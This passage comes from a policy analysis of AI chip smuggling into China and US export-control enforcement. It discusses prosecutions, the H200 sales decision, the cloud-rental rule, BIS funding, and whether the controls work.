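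A network that buys in bulk is probably much harder to replace. To order billions of dollars of servers, Company-1 needed people inside a manufacturer, a plausible data center and a share of a product in short supply everywhere. If Epoch AI's list is roughly representative, two such buyers supplied most of the known volume. The failed orders in the Georgia case show how hard it is for an outsider with a Thai front company to get the same quantities.

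The price evidence fits this. Arresting middlemen in 2025 barely affected the market, while the largest price increase came just after the Super Micro case, which removed an alleged supplier with access to a manufacturer. This is a good argument for concentrating agents on big buyers and company insiders. But it is only one episode, and another large supplier could have emerged since.

### The H200 decision

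When prosecutors announced Operation Gatekeeper in December 2025, the US attorney in Houston called the smuggled H100s and H200s "the building blocks of AI superiority", according to the Department of Justice. Hours later, President Trump approved H200 sales to some customers in China.

The decision has caused prosecutors trouble in court. In early June 2026, Judge Kenneth Hoyt ordered the government to give the defense unpublished presidential materials about the change in policy, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026). The Justice Department asked him to reconsider, arguing that the communications were privileged. Hoyt had indicated that withholding the materials could lead to a dismissal. He postponed the trial of Yuan and Gong, which was due to start on 15 June, without setting a new date.

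The prosecutors have the better legal argument, because the rule in force when the chips moved is the one that applies. Liz Cannon, who used to supervise export cases at the Justice Department, suggested that prosecutors call a Commerce licensing officer to explain to jurors that the President's words did not change any rule at the time. She also thought the judge's view of the White House as part of the prosecution was not entirely surprising, given how publicly the administration directs the department.

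The effect on deterrence is the same whoever wins that argument. Someone deciding whether to smuggle H200s in 2026 can reasonably expect that the government will have approved the sale of thousands of the same chip to China by the time a jury hears the case. Jurors and judges may then see the crime as a paperwork offense. Aaron Zelinsky, another former prosecutor, told Bloomberg that the government was sending mixed messages about the importance of the controls.

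Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules* notes that people often compare export rules with the US tax code because they are complex and constantly revised. The unenforced Diffusion Rule and the suspended Affiliates Rule are examples of this revision.

Blackwell chips, though, have always needed a license for export to China, and Trump has said he doesn't want them to go there for now. Smugglers had moved to Blackwell by mid-2025, so the H200 decision mainly weakens deterrence against smuggling a chip that Blackwell was already replacing.

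Legal sales may also take customers away from smugglers. In April 2025 the United States began to require licenses for the H20, and the Financial Times found more than $1 billion of restricted chips moving through China's gray market in the next three months. Gray-market demand seemed to fall when Washington lifted the restriction in July, according to Epoch AI. The timing suggests a link, but the B200 became widely available in China in the same months, which would have increased smuggling anyway. Licensing the H200 also doesn't help buyers who want a B300 or universities on the Entity List.

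### Companies that want to obey

Enforcement can also quickly affect businesses that never intended to smuggle. Within about ten days of the remote-access rule's announcement on 16 November 2026, chip sellers were telling cloud companies to drop Chinese customers if they wanted more chips. As Singh points out in *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms*, this went further than the rule, which allows rentals below its limit.

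Kasanmascheff's *Nvidia B300 Chip Exporters Have to Find New Buyers* reports that sellers also began looking for new buyers for thousands of B300s apparently meant for data centers with Chinese tenants. Mint's *US closed cloud loophole for China* cites an index in which the hourly price of renting a B300 fell about 7 percent, from $7.72 in late October to $7.19.

Prosecutors took more than two years to indict the first defendants in the Super Micro case, and the indictments didn't change the rules for anyone else. The November rule changed the behavior of large companies in days, before BIS had punished anyone under it. Companies with bank loans and supply contracts have a lot to lose, so even a small chance of a penalty affects their decisions.

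Some of the chips now for sale could still end up in China. A data center that has lost its Chinese tenants holds servers worth about twice as much in Shenzhen as in Kuala Lumpur. Most operators won't risk selling them into China, but only a few need to do so for smuggling to continue.

### "An extremely strong track record"

The Departments of Commerce and Justice say they have "an extremely strong track record of bringing semiconductor smugglers to justice". Their evidence is the seventeen defendants and the increase in penalties. These figures measure enforcement rather than the amount of smuggling, which could grow even as charges and penalties increased. Most of the defendants have also not had a trial.

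Officials could make a stronger case with market evidence. Their largest prosecution came just before the price of a B300 server in China nearly doubled, and poorer buyers fell back on old chips. Those changes are closer to the purpose of the controls than indictments are. But officials would also have to explain why the price hadn't moved after the earlier cases, and why Megaspeed could keep ordering servers after BIS inspected it.

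### Nvidia's "losing proposition"

After Lui's arrest in October 2026, Nvidia said the case showed that smuggling was a losing proposition "legally, economically and technically", according to NDTV Profit. The company does not service or support smuggled systems, and argues that nobody can build a modern data center from them.

The technical claim has some merit. Lennart Heim, an independent policy analyst, told The Wire China that schemes like Gatekeeper probably can't supply the clusters of a hundred thousand chips or more that the leading developers use. ChinaTalk considers it an open question how well engineers outside Nvidia can repair its machines. Heim added, however, that smaller quantities may go to research institutes and military users, who don't need large clusters. The filings on the Shanghai rack suggest that some buyers manage to run even Nvidia's most complicated systems.

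Buying a B300 server to rent out in China became a worse investment in 2026. In April, these servers rented for up to 190,000 yuan a month. At that rent, an owner who paid 7 million yuan needs at least 37 months to earn back the price, before electricity, and the server has no warranty. At the late-2025 price of 4 million yuan, it would have taken 21 months. Some people still buy them, presumably because they need the computing power for their own models or expect rents to rise.

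The claim is doubtful for the sellers. Flying Tiger's two bosses allegedly made $21 million in the Keelung case, and one of them is still a fugitive. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to play down the problem, because Congress is considering chip-tracking requirements that the company opposes.

### More money for BIS

CNAS argued in 2025 that smuggling was widespread partly because BIS lacked resources. By its estimate, the smugglers in three reported cases probably made more than double the bureau's annual budget for enforcing export controls. It asked Congress for $313 million for 2026, an increase of 64 percent. Caleb Withers, a research associate at CNAS, said a single shipment of high-end chips cost more than the yearly enforcement budget, according to CyberScoop.

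The arithmetic of deterrence supports them. If the 27-server smuggler uses the customer's money and faces a 25 percent chance of being caught and serving four years in prison, he gains about $2.4 million on average. Doubling the sentence to eight years reduces that to $1.9 million. Raising the chance of being caught to 35 percent reduces it slightly more, to $1.8 million, without keeping anyone in prison longer. Neither change is nearly enough to make smuggling unprofitable at these values, so more agents would have to come with more seizures.

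CNAS also claimed that extra enforcement would probably pay for itself, because several 2024 smuggling cases could each have led to penalties above $200 million. This argument is unconvincing because shell companies can't pay such penalties, which is also the problem with Lutnick's version of it.

CNAS's proposal to pay whistleblowers is better. Informants would receive a share of the penalty, as they do under the Securities and Exchange Commission's program. Tips helped investigators in the Singapore, Georgia and Gatekeeper cases, and warehouse workers and freight clerks know about diversion long before an export control officer does. But smugglers' companies are often worthless, so Congress would have to let BIS pay rewards from seized chips or a general fund.

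More funding for BIS may also achieve less than its supporters hope. The bureau loses track of checks it has already approved. The Wire China reports that employees have been leaving steadily since the start of 2025, and the bureau would first have to replace them.

### Should the controls exist at all?

Some critics think the controls can't work. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, told AFP that they "restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it", The Korea Times reports. That was accurate in early November 2026 but is less so now that BIS also restricts rentals. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told AFP that Chinese developers were still training their models on cutting-edge Nvidia chips.

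Jensen Huang has warned for years that the controls push Chinese customers toward Chinese chips and so help to create competitors. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese chips are already the largest source of computing power inside China, and Huawei says its next AI chip will be ready three quarters ahead of schedule. But Epoch AI projects that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that figure could drop to about 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory. Controls on memory and chipmaking equipment are part of the reason Huawei's output is still so small.

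The controls are at least partly enforceable. Only about 10 percent of the AI computing power installed worldwide since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there, and smuggled chips make up roughly 3 percent of the global stock by Epoch AI's median estimate. China might have bought less than the United States even without the controls. But a B300 server costs nearly twice as much in Shenzhen as in California, and if the controls weren't limiting supply, the difference would be roughly the cost of freight. The controls raise prices somewhat as a high tariff would, except that smugglers collect the extra money.

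The value of that tariff depends on which Chinese buyers Washington most wants to stop. A company that needs 100,000 chips to train a leading model pays it on every server. Northwestern Polytechnical needed two, so the higher price was at most an inconvenience. Heim expects some smuggling will always continue, because stopping all of it would cost the government more than it is worth. That is tolerable if the policy is meant to slow China's largest AI developers. But BIS also justifies the controls as a way to keep China from developing better weapons, and a military laboratory can do a lot of work with a few dozen chips.
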